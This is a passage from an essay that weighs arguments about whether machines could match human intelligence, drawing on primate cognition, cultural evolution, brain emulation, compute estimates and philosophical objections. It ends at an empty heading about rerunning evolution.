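Even if a human mind is an ape's mind with more capacity, engineers in 2015 had no artificial equivalent of an ape's mind to scale up. Nervous systems had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before *Homo* appeared, and the speed of the last step does not show how difficult the earlier ones were.

Soares replied that dolphins also behave fairly intelligently, and that the last ancestor they share with humans was about the size of a mouse. He thought the building blocks of intelligence probably existed that far back. A critic could still say that engineers will take many centuries to reproduce the intelligence of a mouse, but Soares found that harder to believe, given how fast AI was advancing.

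His reply moves the difficulty further back in time. It assumes that dolphins and humans built on the same inherited parts, although each line might have evolved some of its own, as Moravec thought vertebrates and molluscs had. For the mouse itself, Soares relies on the progress of AI rather than on evolution. That is reasonable, but then the argument doesn't rest on the short time since humans split from other apes. Engineers also haven't followed evolution's order, since they had programs that could write passable essays before they had a robot that could move through a hedgerow as well as a mouse.

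### Apes and small children

If humans differed from apes only in having more of some general capacity, even small children should do better than apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could talk but were years away from reading and school. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant was tested for three to five hours over several days.

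The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |

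Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, which children use to acquire their culture's knowledge. They think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

The equal physical scores are weaker evidence than they look, because guessing hides differences in ability, and participants could get some answers right by guessing in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. If there are two cups to choose from, an animal that knows the answer a fifth of the time will score 60 per cent, and one that knows it twice as often will score only 70. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes.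 Either monkeys and apes are closer in ability than most people think, or the tasks are too coarse to separate them.

Herrmann and colleagues themselves noticed that the children beat the apes on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before handling any objects. They allowed that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the social results could come from capacity too. Someone who learns by watching has to keep up with the demonstrator, and can't slow down or repeat a step. In one experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied a three-stage one. This fits the low scores for learning by watching, but it less easily explains why the children had no overall lead in the physical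 tasks.

### Lost explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case that culture sets humans apart. In an article published by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, he credits humans' success to their ability to learn from others rather than to "raw brainpower". He often cites capable people who died in places where they lacked local knowledge.

Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), describe how Robert Burke and William Wills set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. They left their base camp at Cooper's Creek with two companions and twelve weeks of food. They reached the northern coast, but one man died on the way back, and the other three arrived to find that their support crew had recently left. They tried to live off the land, but couldn't work out how to trap birds and rats or catch fish like those that local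 Aboriginal people gave them. They had seen these people make bread from nardoo, a water fern, so they made some too. Nardoo is poisonous and hard to digest unless properly prepared, and Burke and Wills died even though they seemed to have enough to eat. The Yantruwanta, an Aboriginal group, rescued the last man, John King, who lived with them until a search party came.

The Yantruwanta and the explorers had the same kind of brain, so the difference in how they fared came from knowledge. A clever individual could not easily have worked out that knowledge alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that the cyanide in bitter manioc, a root crop, can do serious harm over the years in amounts too small to taste. A cook who skipped the long soaking and toasting would therefore notice nothing wrong. Henrich and McElreath add that people often follow such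 techniques with little or no idea why they work.

But the explorers' deaths don't show that culture would do as much for a chimpanzee. Testing that requires giving an ape a human upbringing. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project in which a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, both learned from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months of testing, when both were about two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, but had trouble with requests such as "give Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes". He stalled at the level of a small child despite a good deal of human culture. Together with the explorers' failure in the desert without the right culture, this suggests that a human brain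 and the right culture are both necessary.

### Lost tools in Tasmania

If culture stores what individuals can't work out, a society should be able to lose technology without any change in its people's brains. Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* describes a model in which learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Copying is imperfect, and most learners end up worse than the expert. Occasionally someone happens to do better, and others then copy that person. Suppose each learner has one chance in a thousand of outdoing the expert. The chance that at least one will do so is about 10 per cent among 100 learners and over 99 per cent among 5,000. In a small group, then, copying errors can erode a difficult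 skill faster than lucky improvements restore it.

The model's mathematics has held up better than the historical evidence for it. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the model largely holds under more cautious assumptions, although a related model of a much earlier burst of innovation does not. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports the objection that real small populations maintain very complex technologies. The Tasmanian losses are also disputed. A review of the archaeology cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* accepts that Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools, but points out that they made more complex things, including canoes and clothes, after their isolation.

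The same paper reports an experiment in which successive "generations" of people built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over time only when each person had a single predecessor to learn from, and even then the improvement was about the same as for people who worked alone. The researchers suspect that seeing several examples at once overloaded the participants' memory. One person can improve a paper plane in an afternoon, so the result may not apply to technologies such as canoes. Still, Tasmania is weak evidence that more minds mean better technology, and the case for culture is stronger without it.

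### How brains and culture depend on each other

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how culture shapes what groups can think from how humans became cultural. Anyone who credits culture with the difference still has to explain why chimpanzees, which also learn from one another, never built up a comparable stock of knowledge.

Henrich and McElreath suggest that accurate copying set humans apart. Copying the details of a technique lets a learner start where the last generation stopped. A young animal that merely stays near its elders may find the same nuts and work out how to crack them, but it has to reinvent the technique. Social learning may also require a minimum of individual ability. In the simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, it took hold only among agents of intermediate ability.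 Agents that could store very little information gave one another cues too unreliable to be worth following, while very capable agents hardly needed one another.

Culture in turn may have changed the brain. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so 86 billion use 516, a quarter of what the whole body needs. She doubts that an ape on a raw diet could find time to eat enough to support so many neurons, and thinks cooking may have made it possible. People have to learn to cook, so if she is right, a cultural practice helped humans evolve brains with that many neurons.

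Brains can hardly explain the most recent advances in human technology, however. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* finds that marks made by the first modern hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, though less than its later stages. People with the mental capacity for such signs lived for tens of thousands of years without cities. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no culture. The difference was that culture produces useful tools much faster than genes can.

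The more culture explains the difference between humans and apes, the less evolution had to add to the brain, which supports Soares's view that the genetic change was small. But a machine with the equivalent of that small change would then be like a person 40,000 years ago, still lacking most of what it takes to build a rocket.

### One mind or a society

No single person can build a rocket. If it takes 5,000 specialities, from metallurgy to contract law, and a gifted person could master each in two years, learning them all would take 10,000 years. Even hunter-gatherers divide their knowledge among many people. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes this shared knowledge as a "network memory", accompanied by a division of labour that groups can't easily undo. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) calls Henrich's version of the idea the "cultural brain".

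The prediction that AI will have whatever lets humans build rockets could therefore mean several things. The most modest reading requires only that a machine match an able person who can use libraries and work with colleagues. A more demanding one requires that machines together be able to run and extend a technological civilisation without people. The most extreme requires that they be able to recreate it from nothing. That standard is too high, since no living group of humans could meet it, and humans as a species took tens of thousands of years to do so. A machine that needs human books is not less intelligent for it, just as Burke and Wills were not less intelligent than other people for needing someone to tell them about nardoo.

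The reading that requires machines to run a civilisation together fits the word "fully" best, but it adds less to the modest reading than one might expect. A society consists of people along with their records, tools and institutions. If machines could match people in every role, including teacher, manager and legislator, they could use the same records and build institutions of their own. Matching people in every role is the hard part. If a machine equalled a good engineer at a desk but couldn't train a successor or settle a quarrel, making more copies of it wouldn't fill those gaps.

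Language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing, so they begin with much of what culture has accumulated. Developers can also run many copies of one model at once and give each a different job. In Henrich's model, skills decay because learners copy badly, but a computer can copy a trained network without errors. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and Henrich's model depends on learners differing, so that one occasionally does better than the expert. Developers would have to get that variety from different training, different tasks or chance.

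Written records are also incomplete. No book the explorers carried explained how the Yantruwanta prepared nardoo, and much of what a welder or a midwife knows has never been written down. Machines would have to learn it by watching people or by practising, as apprentices do.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers identified a further limit to copying in a simple model, which Henrich and McElreath explain. If the right behaviour in a changing environment is worth 10 points and the effort of finding it alone takes away 4, people who learn for themselves average 6. When copyists are rare, they get nearly 10, because almost everyone they copy has found the right behaviour independently. As copyists multiply, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits. Once they are right only 60 per cent of the time, they also average 6, and the population is no better off than if nobody copied. Copying raises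 the average only if it also lets people build up knowledge that no individual could acquire alone, or makes it easier to find things out. AI systems that only repeated what people had written would run into the same limit once they had to manage without people.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) think that the purpose of large models is roughly to repeat and reorganise what people have written. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. They think it is better to understand the models this way than as intelligent agents. On their view, asking when a language model will become as clever as a person is a mistake, like asking whether a library is as clever as a librarian. If they are right, better models would make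 human society more capable but would not become a rival to it.

This is a good description of much of what people do with language models, and it explains why a model can contain more facts than any professor knows and still not be a professor. It is weaker as an argument against parity, because most of what a professor knows also came from other people, so learning from a culture can't be what disqualifies a machine. A library can't choose a question, run an experiment or correct its books when the result contradicts them. But Farrell and his colleagues are describing large models as a kind of technology, and engineers can build systems around such models that do act, test and learn from what happens. We can find out whether those systems can add to knowledge as people do by giving them problems whose answers nobody has yet written down.

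## Whether a machine could have this ability at all

People exercise the target ability with brains, hands and the things they have made, whether that ability belongs to individuals or to whole societies. Premise 2 of the argument is that machines can do the same work. The brain shows that a physical system can be this capable, but defenders of the premise still need a reason to think that people could build something equally capable from other materials.

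### The emulation argument

Chalmers finds a reason in the idea of copying a brain. His emulation argument has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to fit this description, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. Calling the brain a machine in this sense doesn't imply that it resembles a computer, since a heart and, more or less, a thunderstorm are also machines by this definition.

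Chalmers gives two premises for the claim that a brain can be emulated. The first is that a simulation can follow the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The second is that simulating a machine's smallest processes closely enough will emulate the whole machine. Nobody expects engineers to simulate a brain atom by atom, but if that would work, then some level of detail is sufficient, and a coarser level may be too. For example, simulating every atom in a pocket calculator would predict what it displays, but so would simulating its circuits. Chalmers also notes that simulations of biological machines keep improving, and he sees no limit to this progress.

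Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so an emulated brain would be AI almost by definition. If engineers emulated a good chemist's brain, the emulation would give the same kinds of answers as the chemist and make the same kinds of mistakes.

Several critics reject one or more of these premises. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a collection of replies to Chalmers, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thinks the brain is non-computational, and that the AI researcher Francis Heylighen thinks nobody can separate a brain from its surroundings. An emulated brain with no body or surroundings would indeed struggle to learn a skill like metallurgy. Chalmers answers that engineers could simulate the surroundings too, or put the emulation into a robot that lives among other intelligent beings. This would take more computing but wouldn't need a new argument. The cultural theorist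 Arkady Plotnitsky raises the more basic objection that nobody can simulate the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy.

### Whether a computer can simulate any physical system

Plotnitsky denies a physical form of the Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936, was that a Turing machine can work out anything that a human clerk can by following rules. Such clerks were then called "computers", as Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computability Theses*. The original thesis does not apply to neurons, because a neuron isn't a clerk following written rules.

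In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) turned the Church-Turing thesis into a claim about nature. He proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in a finite form. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, only a finite part of it moves at each step, and a finite rule determines that movement from the state of a finite part. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the real system.

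An ordinary Turing machine fails this standard under Newtonian physics. A pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, and there are more such angles than finite inputs to a computer, so the machine has to round the angle off. Deutsch argued that a quantum computer could meet the standard for every real finite system, so far as physicists then understood the forces of nature. It would do some tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but it could only compute the same functions.

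Chalmers's argument requires only an approximate simulation of the brain. Rounding off the twentieth decimal place would matter only if the brain's abilities depended on differences that small. This seems unlikely, because heat constantly jostles the molecules in a living cell, and a brain that relied on such fine differences would not work reliably from one moment to the next.

Deutsch insisted that his principle is empirical, and compared it to the law that no finite process can cool an object to absolute zero. No thermometer could refute that law directly, since none can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature slightly above it. Physicists instead test detailed theories and check whether the ones that survive agree with the law. Even arithmetic depends on physics. Calculators are possible only because the laws of nature happen to permit devices that add and multiply. Different laws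 might have permitted devices that do things no Turing machine can.

Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of the physical thesis. The modest version is that any physical system that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can. The bold version, used in the emulation argument, is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about a system's behaviour, such as whether the planets will stay in stable orbits for ever. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three are open empirical hypotheses.

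The possible counterexamples they discuss are very unlike brains, however. One is a computer that runs for ever on Earth while an observer near a rotating black hole receives its results within an hour. Another is a source of truly random digits, because no program can generate an endless random sequence. If neurons sometimes fire at random, an emulation would only have to fire at random about as often as they do, not at the same moments. The thesis could therefore be false for systems involving black holes and still be true of brains.

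A more practical difficulty is that the thesis puts no limit on time or memory. A simulation that took a billion years to produce one thought would satisfy it. So physics partly supports the claim that people could emulate a brain in principle, but whether they can do it "before long" depends on neuroscience and engineering.

### Where brain emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas.

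Researchers trying to emulate a brain have got furthest with the fruit fly. They usually begin with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, they stain a dead animal's nervous system with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph these with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published by Berg, Beckett and colleagues in September 2026, maps a male fly's whole central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls this the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

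A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. If the labour of mapping grew in proportion, a human map would take about 23 million years of work, so software would have to do nearly all of it. Researchers have so far mapped only samples of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.

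A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough on its own to simulate the brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how each neuron responds electrically. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from other experiments or adjust them until the model behaves well.

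The simplest approach that Mineault describes is a 2024 simulation of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 10 and inputs of 4, three inputs in quick succession will make a neuron fire, but three widely spaced ones won't. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses in the map by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the wiring to neurons involved in feeding. This is good evidence that a fly's wiring contains a lot of information about what the fly does, since the model was built from almost nothing else.

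More spectacular demonstrations are weaker evidence. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the wiring of an adult fly's brain to control a simulated fly body. The company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. In Eon's model, virtual dust on the antennae activates touch neurons, which set off signals associated with grooming. But the company describes the activity in the visual neurons as "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

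Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group made a fly's body walk using a network based on the wiring of a nematode worm, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, to train a second network that turned the worm network's activity into the fly's leg movements. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. We therefore learn little about a fly's wiring when a fly body walks with the help of a similar trained network.

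Mineault makes the same complaint about most of the amateur demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's map. In one, a virtual fly played Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. The demonstration's creator said the model had overtrained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Getting an intact connectome to sense, decide and move as a fly does is still a research problem, and Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly.

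A human brain would be harder, and not only because it is larger. Flies' brains are wired much alike, and the wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Much of an engineer's knowledge presumably lies in the strengths of synapses, which a connectome does not record. Even for a fly, a brain map may not be enough. A second map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how a fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes control as spread across many local circuits.

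None of this conflicts with Chalmers's slow schedule for brain emulation. He thinks researchers will be able to simulate individual cells, and how their connections change, very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the overall layout of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are not science. The fly models are consistent with the view that emulation is possible, but they are too crude to show that anyone will emulate a human brain within three hundred years.

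### Doing the same work in another way

A machine doesn't have to emulate human reasoning to match it. In *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if some feature of biological reasoning were very hard to build into a machine, a machine might do the same kind of work differently. Deep Blue found winning chess moves by a method very unlike Kasparov's. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while a human player looks at a few promising moves, and its engineers didn't need to know how Kasparov's neurons chose his moves.

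The chess example doesn't prove that every human ability has such a substitute, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, whereas an engineer often has to decide what the problem is. However, if the premises of the emulation argument are true, at least one kind of machine could do all of the work, however long it took to build. Other designs might reach parity sooner. To show that machines can never reach it, a critic has to rule out emulation and every other design.

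Judging a machine by its results also answers the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for a mind. Searle imagined himself in a room, using a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. He argued that a computer is in the same position. Ned Block raised a related objection. Both could accept that engineers might emulate a brain and still deny that the emulation thinks.

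Even if Searle is right and a machine can design a reactor without understanding anything, the reactor still works. Chalmers also believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have understanding and consciousness, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. A lack of real understanding, like a lack of the subjective experience that Soares set aside, would matter only if it made machines fail at some tasks. People could then find those failures by testing, so the dispute would be about performance.

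### How much computing it might take

Even if a machine could do the work in principle, it might need more computing power than anyone can supply. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, which may be less than the power needed to copy one. The estimates are in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does per second.

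Carlsmith relies most on a method that estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. This method produces a very wide range. Suppose a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 operations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. Carlsmith finds estimates in this range plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

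Two other methods serve as checks. One takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does and the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. The other uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Herculano-Houzel's figure of 516 kilocalories a day for the brain comes to about 25 watts, enough to erase at most about 8 × 10^21 bits per second. If each of the brain's operations erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations it can perform per second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

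Current hardware falls well within these figures. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip, now in full production, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Its specification for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 of these chips, for a total of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The table compares the chip and the data centre with Carlsmith's estimates.

| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Rubin chips needed | Brains that the data centre could match |
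|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of his range) | 1/400 | 16 million |
| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 1/4 | 160,000 |
| 10^17 (high end of his range) | 25 | 1,600 |
| 10^21 (under 10% chance of needing more) | 250,000 | about a sixth of one |

These numbers cover only arithmetic. A computer also has to store the data it works on, and each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory. At one byte for each of 200 trillion synapses, a single brain would fill the memory of about 700 chips, and the data centre would have room for 57 brains rather than 160,000. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synapses would have needed 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated anatomy at every step. Storing it would take about 35,000 Rubin chips, most of those in the data centre.

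Memory speed also matters. A Rubin chip can read its entire memory about 67 times a second. If a simulation had to read every stored synapse a thousand times a second, it would run about fifteen times slower than a living brain, no matter how fast the chip did arithmetic.

The larger omission is software. McCarthy made the same complaint about Moravec's hardware estimates in 1976. Carlsmith's figures are for a machine that already has the right program, and he warns that such a program may be very hard to create. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Training a network takes far more computing than using it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. Finding a program with the whole target ability might take even more computing. The computing involved in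 the evolution of that ability is one guide to how much.

Carlsmith also cautions that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Even so, his upper estimates would have to be far too low before hardware became a reason to think that parity is impossible. At 10^21 FLOP/s, matching one brain would take about six such data centres, which would be extremely expensive but possible to build.

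### Arguments that no machine could do it

Some critics think no amount of hardware would give a machine this ability. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that human minds can do something computers can't, and the physicist Roger Penrose later made the argument at greater length. For any system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove the statement, so the statement is true. A computer that proves theorems is such a system. Lucas argued that a human can see that the statement is true, while the computer can't prove it.

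But a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Nobody knows that about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician, and human mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. A person can work out only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. It is also hard to see which step in designing a centrifuge would require recognising that such statements are true.

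Chalmers argues that AI would be possible even if Lucas and Penrose are right about minds. Penrose thinks that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that it is a physical mechanism, so engineers could build devices that use the same processes. AI would then need unusual hardware, and the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false, as Copeland and Shagrir note. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who holds that no Turing machine can match humans, objects that ordinary computers could never create a system more powerful than themselves. Chalmers answers that this limit applies to a computer that works only with its own digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could handle physical materials might assemble a device that uses whatever non-computational processes nature contains.

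In the 1970s, most AI researchers tried to write down knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought human skill didn't work like that. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of rules before changing gear. The history of AI has largely proved him right about that method, but his objection doesn't apply to all machines. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as networks of neurons do. Artificial neural networks also work below that level, without relying on hand-written rules.

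Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, made a similar objection on the blog Rationally Speaking in 2009, after hearing Chalmers lecture. He accepted that intelligence comes from a physical brain, but doubted that it is algorithmic "in the same sense in which computer programs are". His evidence was that computers had become enormously fast and were still nowhere near intelligent. This was a fair reason to doubt that speed alone was enough, but no reason to think that a brain is the only physical device that could be intelligent. The evidence was also limited to the computers of 2009.

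In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would let a computer emulate them. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated the argument under a review of the book. One wrote that computers can't simulate even a single neuron, because biologists don't fully understand how synapses grow and shrink. Others replied that a simulation needs only the details that affect what a neuron does for the brain, and that these may be few. One reader defended part of the book's case by noting that the brain being physical doesn't guarantee that a computer of reasonable size could model it. Even fairly simple chaotic systems can take an unreasonable amount of computing to predict more than a few steps ahead.

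That last point is correct, but it concerns prediction. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, yet their models still produce realistic storms. In the same way, an emulation might soon diverge from what the original engineer would have said and still be a competent engineer. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that even this is out of reach, they have ruled out emulation, but not machines that do the work differently. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though its makers had no model of his brain. To rule out such machines too, someone would have to show either that only a system as hard to model as a brain can do what brains do, or that people could never find a machine that does it another way. Iris van Rooij and colleagues try to prove the second claim, and their argument belongs with premise 3.

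Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) think AI falls short because it isn't alive. In *How Organisms Know the World*, they argue that organisms have goals of their own and keep finding new uses for the things around them, and that nobody can list these uses in advance. A screwdriver, for example, can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape ice off a window. They think an algorithm is confined to the possibilities its designers defined, and conclude that AI that consists of algorithms can't be generally intelligent.

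The difficulty with this argument is that a fixed set of basic moves doesn't imply a fixed list of uses. People have a fixed set of muscles, and nobody listed in advance what they would do with them. Similarly, a program that outputs text can describe a use for a screwdriver that no programmer thought of, because the letters of the alphabet can spell it. Experiments are needed to show whether programs find new uses as well as people do. Chalmers's answer to Heylighen also applies here. If intelligence depends on having goals and a body that can come to harm, engineers can try to build these in. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's conclusion is about AI in its present algorithmic form, so it might not apply to an artificial system that worked more like an organism.

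All these replies assume that the brain is a physical system. René Descartes thought that the mind is not physical and that it moves the body by acting on the brain. If he was right, some of what an engineer's brain does has no physical cause, and a perfect copy of the brain's matter might do nothing useful. Chalmers regards this as perhaps the most important remaining objection. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that people couldn't emulate. He thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical.

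He still grants that human-level AI may be impossible if such processes exist and nobody can emulate or create them. Because people know so little about the brain and consciousness, he does not consider the matter "entirely settled". A defender of Descartes would still have to explain why designing rockets requires the non-physical part, when it might be needed only for feeling pain or seeing red. Neuroscientists could in principle support the view by observing neurons firing in ways that their chemistry and inputs can't explain, but they can't yet track a human brain closely enough to rule it out.

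## What evolution shows about how hard it is

A machine that could design reactors might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to find. Premise 3 is that people can find one without first understanding how the ability works. The best-known reason to accept this premise is that natural selection produced the human brain without any such understanding.

Chalmers turned this into a second argument for the conclusion of his emulation argument, that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters. It has two premises:

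- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers thinks people should in principle be able to get the same result much faster, because they have foresight and evolution did not. He notes that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck, a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or help from a superior intelligence. To deal with these objections, he adds to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who thinks humans exist through extraordinary luck can now reject the first.

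### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that are easy to confuse. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
- If it is not hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
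- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.

"Not hard" means roughly that evolution would produce human intelligence on most planets with life, by a smooth path of small improvements. Shulman and Bostrom accept that human intelligence evolved, and are willing to grant the last premise. The argument depends mainly on the two middle premises, one of which rules out extraordinary luck and the other of which compares engineers with evolution.

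The comparison with engineers needs its own evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone optimistic enough about AI researchers' inventiveness wouldn't need evolution as a reason for optimism. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give some reasons to think engineers are better than evolution at finding designs. Evolution never produced supersonic flight or a fission reactor, and people managed both within a few decades. Evolution has huge populations and a great deal of time, but people have theories and can plan. Shulman infers that whatever evolution can produce should be well within engineers' reach. There are exceptions so far, since no engineer has built a machine that makes copies of itself from grass and water, as rabbits do.

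The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, doesn't depend on engineers being clever. It keeps the first two premises and adds that people will soon be able to do as much searching on a computer, within a human timescale, as natural selection did. They would use a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate designs, discards the worst and makes randomly altered copies of the rest. This argument also fails if humans exist through extraordinary luck, but its premise about computers can be checked with arithmetic.

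### The cost of rerunning evolution

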